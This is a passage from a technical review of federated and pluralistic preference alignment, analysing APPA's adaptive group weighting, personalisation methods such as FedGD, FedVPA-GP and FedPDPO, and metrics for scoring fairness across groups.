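APPA keeps the loop in which groups score rollouts and changes only what the server does with the scores. For each group $g$ the server stores one number, the history $h_g$, which starts at 0. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server sends a rollout to every group.
2. Each group scores answer $j$ against its PluralLLM predictions and returns a reward $r_{g,j}$ between 0 and 1.
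3. The server turns the histories from earlier rounds into weights that sum to one, with $T=0.1$:

$$w_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/T}}$$

4. It computes the Fairness Index (FI) of the batch, a number from 0 to 1 that is 1 when all groups give the same reward.
5. If FI is below 0.99, it combines the $N$ rewards for each answer with the formula below. If FI is 0.99 or more, it takes their plain mean.

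$$\mathrm{Agg}_j=\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\,w_g r_{g,j}}\Big)$$

6. It runs a PPO update on the combined rewards.
7. It updates each history with the group's average reward $\bar r_g$ over the batch: $h_g\leftarrow 0.8\,h_g+0.2\,\bar r_g$.

Srewa and colleagues write the weights as $\alpha_g$, which are different from the $\alpha$ in the log-mean-exp rule. A round's influence on the history roughly halves every three rounds. All histories start at 0, so all groups have equal weight in the first round, and differences build up over the next ten or so rounds.

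For example, three groups with histories of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 score the only answer in a batch at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The FI is 0.974, so the server uses the adaptive formula, and the combined reward is 0.235.

| Group | History | Weight | Reward | Share of influence on the update | New history | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.140 | 0.9 | 0.118 | 0.86 | 0.113 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.231 | 0.8 | 0.206 | 0.80 | 0.205 |
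| C | 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.6 | 0.677 | 0.68 | 0.682 |

Group C did worse than it had in the past, so its weight rises further. All three groups still influence the update, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would train on group C alone.

### A reward divided by the number of groups

The combined reward of 0.235 is far below every group's own score. The weighted average of the three rewards is 0.688, and a third of that is 0.229, so APPA's formula comes close to a weighted average divided by the number of groups. With many groups each product $w_g r_{g,j}$ is small, and for small $z$ both $e^z\approx 1+z$ and $\log(1+z)\approx z$ hold, which gives

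$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g}e^{\,w_g r_{g,j}}\Big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_g w_g\,r_{g,j}$$

The approximation is poor when one group holds nearly all the weight. If that group's reward is 0.7 and $N$ is large, the true value is about 45% higher than the approximation. The log-mean-exp rule doesn't shrink rewards like this, because it divides by $\alpha$ at the end. APPA has no single $\alpha$ to divide by, so Srewa and colleagues omit the division.

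Dividing every reward by the same number doesn't change which answer scores highest, but it can change the reward's size relative to the KL penalty. Suppose there are 20 groups with equal weights, and a change to the policy would raise all their rewards from 0.7 to 0.8. The combined reward rises by 0.1 under the average rule and by 0.005 under APPA. With the penalty coefficient of 0.05 that Srewa and colleagues use, the change is worth making under the average rule if it adds less than 2 to the KL divergence, and under APPA only if it adds less than 0.1, so APPA would keep the model much closer to its starting point.

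Whether this happens depends on when the server whitens the rewards, or rescales them to have a standard deviation of 1 within a batch. If it whitens the combined group rewards before subtracting the KL penalty, the factor of $1/N$ disappears. If it subtracts the penalty first, whitening rescales both together, and the penalty stays about $N$ times as heavy relative to the groups' preferences.

The APPA paper puts whitening before the PPO update, followed by a cap at ±5, but the KL penalty could be subtracted either before or after whitening. APPA's code builds on TRL, a reinforcement learning library. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* treats the KL penalty as a part of the reward that doesn't come from scores, and *ppo norm* (2023), a technical note, reports that TRL whitens the reward token by token. Together they suggest that TRL subtracts the penalty before whitening by default. If so,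 some of the difference between APPA and the average rule could come from a stronger pull towards the starting model. Multiplying APPA's combined reward by $N$ would largely remove this uncertainty.

### Where the weights lead

Srewa and colleagues argue that a single fixed $\alpha$ can't reproduce APPA's behaviour. That is true of the path training takes, but not necessarily of the end point. The following derivation is not in their paper.

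Let $R_g(\theta)$ be group $g$'s average reward under a policy with weights $\theta$, and suppose the server uses an exact weighted average of the rewards. Each update then moves the policy along $\sum_g w_g\nabla R_g$. Once training settles, each history equals the group's current average, $h_g=R_g(\theta)$. The factor $e^{1/T}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the weights and cancels:

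$$w_g=\frac{e^{-R_g/T}}{\sum_k e^{-R_k/T}}$$

Now apply the log-mean-exp rule with $\alpha=-1/T$ to the groups' average rewards and take its gradient:

$$A(\theta)=-T\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{-R_g/T}\Big),\qquad \nabla A=\sum_g\frac{e^{-R_g/T}}{\sum_k e^{-R_k/T}}\,\nabla R_g$$

The two directions are the same, so both methods have the same stationary points, where the gradient is zero and training can stop. A KL penalty of equal strength adds the same term to each, so their stationary points still match. With $T=0.1$, the matching value is $\alpha=-10$, and both methods reach a yes-share of about 0.567 in the running example.

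The published formula matches this only approximately. A group's influence on the update is proportional to $w_g e^{w_g r_{g,j}}$, which is slightly more uneven than the weights alone. Without the switch to averaging, the formula settles at about 0.562 in the running example. The exponential also gives a little extra influence to groups that like the answer. With two groups of equal weight, rewards of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to 0.355, while two rewards of 0.7 combine to 0.350, so the formula scores the unequal pair slightly higher and violates the Pigou–Dalton axiom. The effect shrinks as the number of groups grows. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that a larger weight doesn't guarantee a larger influence on every answer.

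A server needs estimates of the group averages to apply the log-mean-exp rule to them. One batch may give poor estimates, so the history pools several. The history also prevents overshooting. Suppose, in the running example, that the model started at 0.633 and moved to the best $x$ for the current weights in every round. If the weights depended only on the latest round, $x$ would swing to 0.425, 0.797 and 0.237. With the 0.8 decay, it goes to 0.425, 0.512 and 0.547 and then approaches 0.567. PPO's small steps also damp the swings.

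Group Robust Preference Optimization also adjusts weights gradually, but it keeps multiplying a group's weight upward for as long as that group's loss stays higher. In APPA, a steady gap of 0.1 between two groups' histories gives a constant weight ratio of 2.7. APPA therefore settles on a compromise between the average and the per-group minimum, however long training lasts.

### How strongly the temperature acts

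The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the weights respond to a gap between histories. A gap of 0.02 multiplies the ratio of two weights by only $e^{0.2}=1.22$. The table assumes an exact weighted average and no switch to averaging.

| $T$ | Matching $\alpha$ | Weights for histories 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 | Weight ratio for a gap of 0.02 | Yes-share in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.311, 0.327, 0.362 | 1.02 | 0.617 |
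| 0.1 | −10 | 0.140, 0.231, 0.629 | 1.22 | 0.567 |
| 0.02 | −50 | 0.001, 0.007, 0.993 | 2.72 | 0.550 |

In the APPA experiments, PPO started from a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B that averaged 0.786 across countries and scored 0.779 for the worst-served country. A history gap of 0.007 gives that country only 7% more weight than a country at the average. The US demographic groups were much further apart, with an average of 0.835 and a low of 0.714, so the same temperature gives the lowest group about 3.4 times the weight of a group at the average.

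The temperature's effect also depends on whether the histories include the format score. This score makes up 15% of each training reward and checks that the model has written a valid list of shares. It is the same for every group, so including it shrinks the gaps by 15% and makes $T=0.1$ act like 0.118. Srewa and colleagues' 2025 paper gives the weight formula both with $T=0.1$ and without dividing by $T$. The second version effectively sets $T$ to 1, which brings the rule close to plain averaging. In the APPA experiments, they kept $T$, the decay and the FI threshold fixed and left a fuller search to future work.

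### The switch to averaging

Srewa and colleagues argue that further reweighting could destabilise training once rewards are nearly uniform. They chose a cutoff of 0.99 to keep the adaptive formula active for most of the run.

The threshold is looser than it sounds, because an FI of 0.99 on a single question allows a standard deviation between groups of about 10% of the mean reward. Two groups with rewards of 0.93 and 0.77 have an FI of 0.991 and count as nearly uniform, although the same gap between their histories would give the lower group five times the other's weight. In the running example, the FI is already 0.994 at the average rule's solution of 0.633, so the full APPA procedure would settle there and give the 0.2 group no more than the average rule does.

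When the average rule's solution has an FI below the threshold, the model can get stuck near the point where the FI equals the threshold. This happens in the earlier case of nine groups at 0.9 and one at 0.2. The average rule gives an $x$ of 0.83, where the FI is 0.985, so the adaptive weights start to pull $x$ down towards 0.66. At about 0.78 the FI reaches the threshold of 0.99, so averaging resumes and $x$ starts to rise again.

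| Rule | Yes-share $x$ | Reward from the nine groups | Reward from the tenth group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.83 | 0.995 | 0.603 |
| Adaptive weights with the switch | 0.78 | 0.985 | 0.666 |
| Adaptive weights without the switch | 0.66 | 0.942 | 0.788 |

The switch also changes the scale of the reward. In the worked round above, averaging would have raised the combined reward from 0.235 to 0.767, and with 20 groups the jump is roughly twentyfold. Unless the reward is whitened before the KL penalty, the pull towards the starting model suddenly weakens whenever the FI crosses 0.99.

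The FI compares groups on each question, but the weights depend on histories that average over questions, so APPA does little about conflicts that cancel out across questions. For example, Policy A from the previous section favoured one group on the first question and the other on the second. Its FI of 0.92 makes the adaptive formula active, but both groups average 0.7 and therefore get equal weight.

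In the 2025 version, the threshold was 0.9, which two groups with rewards of 1 and 0.5 just meet. The fine-tuned model in that experiment started with an FI of 0.97 on cosine similarity. When cosine similarity was the training reward, the adaptive rule was therefore probably identical to the average rule from the first round onward. In the 2026 experiments, the starting FI on the main country measure was about 0.94, so the weights did affect the aggregation.

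### Groups that stay low

Srewa and colleagues describe APPA as self-correcting because a group's weight falls as its rewards improve. This assumes that the rewards can improve. The formula uses $1-h_g$, the distance to a perfect reward of 1, as if every group could reach 1.

The faulty scorer from the previous section in effect lowers all the 0.2 group's rewards by 0.3. With adaptive weights, this multiplies the group's weight by $e^{3}$, or about 20, relative to the others. Without the switch, the model settles at about 0.41 instead of 0.567, a smaller shift than under the plain minimum.

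Noise in the targets has a similar effect. PluralLLM works from a random sample of the group's survey answers, so the target for a question can vary between draws. If the target varies around the true share with a standard deviation of 0.2, the squared-distance reward is lower by $0.2^2=0.04$ on average, whatever $x$ the model chooses. That raises the group's weight by about half. The running history smooths out the fluctuations but can't remove the lower average. The remedy from the previous section, measuring each group against its best attainable reward, would correct for both problems. In APPA, that reward would replace the 1 in the formula.

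New groups also need special treatment. All the groups in the APPA experiments took part from the beginning, so their histories rose together. If a group joined later with a history of 0 when the others stood at 0.8, it would start with almost 3,000 times the weight of any other group and, among 20 groups, more than 99% of the total. Starting it at the average of the existing histories would avoid this.

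### Other meanings of "adaptive"

Several methods with similar names adapt to something other than past rewards. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) combines preferences through juries and voting rules and is unrelated to APPA.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Replacing Parameters with Preferences*, adapt the weights to each input. They align models that answer questions about images, and each client trains a reward model on its own comparisons. The clients upload these reward models, which the server passes on to all of them, and together they train a small network called a router by FedAvg. The router reads a question and an answer and assigns a weight to each client's reward model:

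$$R_{\text{mix}}(q,y)=\sum_{k}a_k(q,y)\,R_k(q,y),\qquad \sum_k a_k(q,y)=1$$

It is trained to predict which answer the clients' annotators preferred. During reinforcement learning, the router picks one reward model for each answer, so the others don't need to run.

The policy's answers change as it trains, so Lu and colleagues keep updating the router with a method called Thompson sampling. It adds random noise to the router's estimate of how useful each reward model would be, with more noise where the estimate is less certain, and picks the highest. This leads the router to try reward models that it knows little about. The feedback is a single bit meant to record whether the training objective improved. (As printed, the formula gives 1 when the objective fails to rise, which contradicts the description and may be a slip.)

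The experiment had three clients, which specialised in medical images, text within images and detailed descriptions. The table shows average scores from an AI judge, apparently out of 10.

| Source of the reward | Medical | Text in images | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different reward models, averaged | 7.40 | 8.76 | 4.97 |
| Three different reward models, with router | 8.25 | 8.73 | 7.73 |
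| Same architecture, reward models merged by FedAvg | 8.25 | 9.05 | 8.08 |
| Same architecture, baseline from Srewa and colleagues' 2025 paper | 8.32 | 8.77 | 8.25 |
| Same architecture, with router | 8.58 | 9.06 | 8.15 |

The router helped most when one client had a weak reward model that lowered the average. When all three clients used the same architecture, its lead was small, and it came second on detailed descriptions, although Lu and colleagues claim it had the highest average score in all three domains. With different reward models, updating the router during training raised the medical score from 7.81 to 8.25 but lowered the description score from 7.87 to 7.73. Lu and colleagues report a single random seed, so the smaller differences may be noise.

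The router is trained to find the most reliable scorer, which suits clients that are expert in different subjects, but nothing in this favours a badly served group. If three countries disagree about the same survey question, the router receives the same question and answer as input whichever country's comparisons it is trained on. It can therefore only learn one compromise, and FedAvg gives the clients with the most comparisons the most influence over it.

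*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) adapts the result to what the system knows about the user. It builds on the voting procedure in *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021). An urn holds balls labelled with the possible decisions. A random voter draws two balls, and the option they prefer becomes the decision. The losing ball gets the winner's label, and both balls go back in the urn. Occasionally, a randomly drawn ball gets a random label, so no option is lost permanently. Brandl and Brandt prove that the decisions come to approximate a maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over the options that no other option or mixture can beat by majority in head-to-head votes. If one option beats every other, the maximal lottery always picks it.

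This can conflict with protecting the worst-served group. In the running example, with groups of equal size, 63% of people prefer yes. When a voter draws one ball of each kind, the no ball is more likely to become a yes ball than the reverse, so almost all the balls in the urn become yes balls. A model that always answers yes gives the three groups rewards of 0.99, 0.96 and 0.36.

The maximal lottery respects majorities where pooled RLHF may not. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) simulates the same pattern of rankings as the earlier Borda example, in which pooling put B first although 60% of people preferred A to each alternative. In the simulation, RLHF gives the Borda winner a probability close to 1, while a method based on maximal lotteries converges to the majority's choice.

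Heymann's *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (2025) replaces the urn with a small neural network that takes an embedding of the user and outputs the number of balls for each option, so different kinds of users effectively have different urns. After each comparison, training nudges the network towards one more ball for the winner and one fewer for the loser. The paper tests this on simulated voters who prefer whichever option lies closest to them in space. The system could distinguish only two groups of voters, and it recovered the correct maximal lottery for each.

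The test used a short, fixed list of options and no language model. Heymann notes that the method still needs trials at scale and may need to use data more efficiently. If such a system could recognise the three groups in the running example, it would answer yes to the 0.9 and 0.8 groups and no to the 0.2 group. Each group's majority would get its preferred answer, but the minority within each group would still have no influence.

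## When one shared model cannot serve every group

An aggregation rule can only choose among the answers that a single model could give. Suppose one group unanimously answers yes to a question and another unanimously answers no, so their yes-shares are 1 and 0. A model that doesn't know whom it is serving has to give both groups the same $x$. Under the running example's formula, their rewards are

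$$1-(1-x)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-x^2$$

Any change in $x$ that raises one reward lowers the other. The most that the worse-off group can get is 0.75, at $x=0.5$.

The average, the minimum, the Nash product and APPA's adaptive weights all lead to 0.5 here, because the two groups' preferences are mirror images. Both groups then give the same reward, so the Fairness Index is a perfect 1, even though the model's output goes against each group's preference half the time. More data or longer training wouldn't change this.

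For two groups whose yes-shares are $d$ apart, a shared model can give the worse-off group a reward of at most $1-d^2/4$. A gap of 0.2 lowers each group's reward by only 0.01, while the gap of 0.7 in the running example lowers it by 0.12. If the group being served is known, the model can give both groups a reward of 1. This is the argument for personalisation. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define personalisation as tailoring a model to individual users' preferences. In federated training, it often means giving each client or cluster its own model or adapter.

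### Is a compromise pluralistic?

Some researchers argue that a single compromise isn't pluralistic alignment. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that methods with one reward model "implicitly enforce a consensus that does not exist". In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to FedBiscuit, because its several selectors still vote to train one language model for everyone.

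Whether they are right depends on which form of pluralism the developer wants. An $x$ of 0.5 fails as a steerable answer because neither group holds that view. But if the two groups are equal in size, 0.5 is exactly the population's yes-share, so the same model satisfies distributional pluralism.

The main reply is that some outputs must be shared. A town publishes one leaflet about its traffic plan, and a committee issues one statement. A rule about refusing dangerous requests also has to apply to everyone, because the harm may fall on people outside the user's group. In these cases someone has to choose how to weigh the groups.

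The objection is much stronger for private advice. If two users ask the same question about wording a letter, neither loses anything when the other gets a different answer, so a compromise needlessly makes both worse off.

### A compromise as a starting point

Kim and colleagues show that a shared reward model that serves no group well can still be a good starting point for personalisation. They had GPT-4o-mini write pairs of answers that differed in one respect, either level (elementary or PhD) or tone (humorous or serious). They simulated 40 clients in four groups, one for each combination of preferences, so clients from different groups often gave opposite labels to the same kind of pair.

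The table shows the percentage of test comparisons that the reward models predicted correctly, before and after ten steps of training on each client's own data. The balanced setting has ten clients per group. The unbalanced setting has groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 clients, and three-quarters of the clients prefer elementary answers.

| Starting model | Balanced, before | Balanced, after | Unbalanced, before | Unbalanced, after |
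|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 50.5 | 52.2 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| One model per true group | 92.2 | 91.5 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| One model, FedAvg | 50.4 | 93.5 | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| One model, FedAvg with every group in each round | – | – | 55.0 | 92.4 |

In the balanced setting, the FedAvg model starts at chance level but overtakes the group-specific models within ten steps. Kim and colleagues explain this by separating two things a client has to learn: how to detect which answer is more advanced or funnier, and which side to prefer. All clients need the first skill, so averaging their models reinforces it. They disagree only on the second, and averaging cancels their opposing preferences. The averaged model can therefore tell the answers apart but has almost no preference between them, so a client can quickly adapt it to prefer either side.

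When one side has more clients, the two sides only partly cancel out. On the comparisons it got wrong, the unbalanced FedAvg model scored the rejected answer an average of about 27 points above the preferred one, compared with 2.3 points in the balanced setting. Ten steps moved the unbalanced model in the right direction, but not nearly far enough.

Kim and colleagues' method, FedGD, restores the balance without knowing the groups in advance:

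1. For the first half of training, the server uses several reward models to group the clients, much as FedBiscuit does.
2. It then fixes the groups and discards these models.
3. For the second half, it trains one new reward model, sampling clients from small groups more often. It weights clients by data size within a group and gives every group equal weight in the final average.
4. Each client tunes the resulting model on its own comparisons.

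The server therefore averages the starting point, with equal weights. The groups don't have to be exactly right. With two discovered groups instead of four, accuracy after ten steps was still 91.0%.

FedGD's benefit over FedAvg is mostly speed. When Kim and colleagues doubled the training to 400 rounds, FedAvg also recovered in the unbalanced setting, reaching 90.6% after ten local steps and 93.8% after 80, the same as FedGD. Kim (2026), in *Global Federated Learning strategies for building efficient personalized models*, similarly limits the advantage of a single starting model to cases where clients can do enough local tuning.

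The gains were smaller with real people. Kim and colleagues used comparisons of Reddit post summaries made by 34 annotators, and gave each client 240 local steps.

| Training before local tuning | Qwen2-0.5B | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, each client alone | 54.6% | 61.1% | 67.7% |
| One model, pooled data | 61.0% | 64.5% | 66.4% |
| FedBiscuit's clusters | 57.1% | – | – |
| One model, FedAvg | 63.0% | 68.5% | 71.5% |
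| FedGD | 64.4% | 70.3% | 72.4% |

On the smallest model, FedGD's lead over FedAvg is 24 of 1,700 test comparisons in a single run. The advantage over training alone is more convincing, but it shrinks as the base model improves.

Kim and colleagues report the mean and spread across clients, and separate curves for the synthetic groups, but they don't give a score for the worst-served client in their main results. Such a score would be unreliable anyway, because each client has only 50 test comparisons. With that few, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.8 points, which is the spread they found for FedGD on the smallest model. The experiments also stop at reward models. A developer would still have to use each reward model to train or steer a language model before clients received different answers.

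### Inferring the type of user

Koo and colleagues keep one language model but give it an extra input that describes the user. Their method, FedVPA-GP, uses a selector like the one in FedBis and adds a latent vector $z$, a list of 32 numbers that represents a client's type of preference. An encoder on the client infers $z$ without type labels, using the difference between the base model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers in the client's own comparisons.

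When each client has little data, $z$ tends to become useless. Training penalises each client's $z$ for moving away from a common prior, and a handful of comparisons can't outweigh the penalty. All clients then end up with nearly the same $z$, a failure known as posterior collapse. Koo and colleagues counter this by replacing the fixed prior with a mixture of other clients' distributions, in which each client learns how much weight to give each peer. The server also clusters the clients by their average $z$, and training pulls each client towards a reference point for its cluster.

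The server averages the selector and encoder weights, counting each participating client equally, while the weights on peers stay local. Afterwards, the selector labels pairs of answers for different values of $z$, and the server uses these labels to train one policy that takes $z$ as input.

In the tests, half the clients held only comparisons labelled for helpfulness and the other half only comparisons labelled for harmlessness. GPT-4o judged how often the trained Gemma-2B gave a better answer than a frozen baseline. FedDPO is the version of federated DPO from *OpenFedLLM* (2024).

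| Method | Helpfulness, 10 clients | Harmlessness, 10 clients | Helpfulness, 100 clients | Harmlessness, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDPO | 52.3% | 83.1% | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| FedBiscuit | 51.7% | 82.5% | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Latent vector, fixed prior, no clustering | 66.8% | 89.2% | 53.3% | 80.4% |
| FedVPA-GP | 73.2% | 96.3% | 60.2% | 92.5% |

FedVPA-GP also protected the less common type of client. In a test with the smaller Qwen-2 and ten clients, the harmlessness win rate was 89.2% with an even split and 87.2% when only two clients held harmlessness data. FedBiscuit's rate fell from 75.1% to 70.2%. New clients could use the system without further training if they had some labelled comparisons from which to infer $z$. Their win rates were two to three points below those of clients that took part in training. The extra components made each round about 18% slower than with FedDPO.

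The formula for the selector raises a doubt about where these gains come from:

$$\text{scores}(s_A,s_B\mid z)=\text{base}(s_A,s_B)+f(z)$$

The term $f(z)$ adjusts the scores for choosing A and B by an amount that depends only on $z$, not on the answers' content. For a fixed $z$, it can make the selector favour whichever answer comes first, but when the order varies, it can't make the selector choose the helpful answer for one client and the harmless one for another. The policy combines $z$ with the text, so it doesn't have this limitation, but it learns from labels produced by the selector, which does. The code may differ from the formula, so an independent replication would be useful.

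Koo and colleagues report results by type of preference rather than by client, so a badly served client within either half would go unnoticed. The two halves also held different comparisons, which is an easier case than two groups that want opposite answers to the same question.

### Keeping part of the model on the client

Another approach is to average only part of each client's model and keep the rest local. The aggregation rule then has a smaller effect, but still some. Suppose each group in the running example can privately shift the shared $x$ by up to 0.2. The average rule sets the shared value to 0.567 and gives the worst-served group a reward of 0.972, while the minimum rule sets it to 0.55 and gives that group 0.978. Without the private shifts, the rewards were 0.812 under the average rule and 0.878 under the minimum rule.

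FedPDPO and pFedDPO divide the model in opposite ways. In FedPDPO, Zhu and colleagues freeze the base model and have the server average a LoRA adapter, weighting clients by data size. Each client keeps three parts of its own: the output layer that turns the network's features into words, a small module that adjusts those features, and a reward head that scores whole answers. Clients alternate between training these parts and training the shared adapter. The method adds the difference between the reward head's scores for two answers to the difference DPO computes, and gives the reward head more weight as training goes on.

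Zhu and colleagues first measured how much differences between clients hurt ordinary DPO. On comparisons of secure and insecure code, average accuracy across 11 clients was 87.2% when their data was similar and 80.3% when it differed. The lowest client score fell much more, from 78% to 60%.

In the next experiment, three clients had entirely different tasks: answering questions with web sources (WebGPT), writing Python code (PyDPO) and following general instructions (UltraFeedback). The table shows how often DistilGPT2 assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. FedPer is an older personalisation method that averages the body of the network and keeps the output layer local.

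| Method | WebGPT | PyDPO | UltraFeedback | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with DPO | 52.9% | 85.5% | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| FedPer with DPO | 55.4% | 88.4% | 68.0% | 70.6% |
| FedPDPO | 58.9% | 91.5% | 69.9% | 73.4% |

The worst-served client gained six points over plain averaging but remained fairly close to chance. Zhu and colleagues also list individual client accuracies for their other experiments in an appendix, which makes their paper the most useful of these on this point. But the main comparison includes no clients that trained alone, so it can't show how much clients gained from sharing. The clients also differed more in their tasks than in their values.

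In pFedDPO, described in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (Jiang and Sarkar, 2026), each client trains both the base model and a LoRA adapter but keeps the adapter private. The server averages only the base models, with equal weights. Uploading the base model requires sending much more data than uploading an adapter would. For one 768 by 768 weight matrix, a client uploads 589,824 numbers, while a typical adapter for the same matrix has 12,288.

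The argument for this design is theoretical. In Jiang's earlier bound for federated DPO, $\kappa^2$ measured how much the clients' gradients disagree. With private adapters, the corresponding part of the bound becomes

$$16L^2\eta^2E\,\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2+C\varepsilon_\phi$$

Here $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ is the disagreement that remains after each adapter has absorbed what it can, and $C\varepsilon_\phi$ accounts for adapters that haven't finished training. In the running example, if each group could shift $x$ by any amount, the adapters would absorb all the disagreement and $\kappa_{\mathrm{eff}}^2$ would be zero. A larger adapter can absorb more but takes longer to train, so an intermediate size works best.

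The experiments don't yet show a benefit to users. Five clients, each with 120 comparisons, trained DistilGPT-2 for 80 rounds. The shared model's gradient was smaller under pFedDPO than under FedDPO, but accuracy was comparable. Individual clients ended with about 75% to 85% accuracy, measured on the same comparisons they had trained on, so some of this could be memorisation. Jiang and Sarkar plot results for every client under pFedDPO but don't do so for FedDPO in the main comparison, so it is unclear whether the worst-served client gained anything.

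### Clusters when data are scarce

Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026), in *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, study clients that have only 20 examples each and weigh objectives such as helpfulness and safety differently. Their method, Approximate Pareto Optimality (APO), groups clients whose models currently fall short on the same objectives. It averages updates within each group to produce a starting model, which every client then tunes on its 20 examples.

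In a preliminary test with 15 clients, sharing raised a measure of the range and quality of achievable trade-offs from 0.728 with local training alone to 0.820. APO also beat a single FedAvg starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B, the average score weighted by clients' preferences rose from 0.76 to 0.83 on one dataset and from 0.74 to 0.79 on another.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found clusters unnecessary. One likely reason is that their synthetic clients each had more than a thousand training comparisons, enough to move a neutral model toward their preferences. Another is that APO's starting models get extra training to make them easy to adapt. The FedAvg baseline lacks this training, so clustering may account for only part of the gain.

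An average can also hide a group that benefits little. With Qwen2.5-3B on UltraFeedback, APO raised the average score over eight clusters from 0.61 to 0.67, but the lowest cluster's score rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. Yang and colleagues don't give scores for individual clients in their main results.

| Method | What the server averages | What is personal | Results for the worst served |
|---|---|---|---|
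| FedGD | Reward models, with equal weight per discovered group | The reward model after local tuning | Averages by synthetic group; spread across clients |
| FedVPA-GP | Selector and encoder, with equal weight per participating client | The latent vector and weights on peers | By preference type only |
| FedPDPO | Adapter, weighted by data size | Output layer, feature module and reward head | Individual clients |
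| pFedDPO | Base model, with equal weight per participating client | Adapter | Individual clients, on training data only |
| APO | Starting models within clusters, weighted by data size | The model after tuning on 20 examples | By cluster only |

### Choosing between one model, clusters and personal adapters

If the output has to be shared, the developer needs one model and an aggregation rule. Otherwise, three measurements can guide the choice.

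1. **Disagreement between groups.** The developer puts the same questions to every group and compares their answer shares. Small samples create gaps by chance, so a useful baseline is the gap between two random halves of the same group. If the groups differ little more than that, one model is enough. On yes/no questions, $d^2/4$ gives a rough idea of what sharing costs.
2. **Data per client.** The developer holds back some comparisons from each client and tests a shared model, a cluster model, a personal adapter and a model trained on that client alone. With around 20 examples, a client probably needs a shared or cluster starting point. With hundreds, a personal adapter becomes realistic. The test should include the lowest-scoring clients, provided each has enough held-back comparisons for a reliable score.
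3. **Knowledge of the user's group.** If the system knows the group when someone asks a question, it can use that group's cluster model or put the group's name in the prompt. If it doesn't, but the user has labelled some comparisons, it can infer a latent type. If it has neither, a shared model is the only option, though for contested questions it could set out both views.

Clustering suits a population with a few stable types of client, and personal adapters suit one in which nearly every client is different. The two also work well together, since an adapter can start from a cluster's model.

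### What personalisation costs

Personalisation shifts work to the clients, who have to supply labelled comparisons and often computing time. Clients with the least data get the least reliable personal parts. They may also have had little influence on the shared part, particularly where the server weights clients by data size, as in FedPDPO.

Guessing a user's group can serve users worse than a shared compromise. Suppose the groups with yes-shares of 0 and 1 are equal in size, and the system identifies a user's group correctly with probability $q$. If it always gives the guessed group's answer, the average reward is $q$, which beats the shared model's 0.75 only when $q$ is above 0.75. A more cautious system gives the guessed group's answer with probability $q$, which raises the average reward to $1-q(1-q)$. With $q=0.9$, the average is 0.91, but the misidentified tenth of users get only 0.19,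 and a table of average rewards by group wouldn't show this.

Personal models can also reinforce what a group already thinks. If the reward measures how closely a model matches the current distribution of the group's answers, training penalises any departure from it, including an argument that might have changed people's minds. Koo and colleagues warn of "filter bubbles" and suggest that modelling harmlessness explicitly reduces the risk. But their system treats harmlessness as one of the user types, so it gives little protection to users the encoder assigns to the other type. Safety rules therefore belong in the part of the model that all clients share. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues argue that the field lacks standard ways to assess personalised preference learning, and propose testing for fairness and unintended effects as well as performance.

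## Measuring fairness and designing a comparison

To compare the fairness of two aggregation rules, researchers have to score the model's answers for each group and summarise the scores. Choices at either step can change which rule appears fairer.

### Scoring one answer

For example, a survey question might have four options ordered from "very good" to "very bad", with a group's target distribution being 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. One model predicts 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, which puts most of the probability one option away from the group's top choice. Another predicts 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, which puts most of it at the opposite end of the scale.

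The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the share that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. With $K$ options, the reward is $1-W_1/(K-1)$. Both models misplace a share of 0.6, the first by one step and the second by three.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares the group's distribution $p$ and the model's distribution $y$ with their midpoint $m=(p+y)/2$:

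$$\mathrm{JSD}=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,m)$$

The reward is $1-\mathrm{JSD}$. Cosine similarity treats the two distributions as arrows and takes the cosine of the angle between them, $p\cdot y/(\|p\|\,\|y\|)$.

| Score | Model that is one step off | Model at the opposite end |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein reward | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| JS reward (logarithms to base 2) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
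| Cosine similarity | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Only the Wasserstein reward accounts for the order of the options, so it suits scales such as "very good" to "very bad". JS and cosine suit options with no natural order, such as a list of countries.

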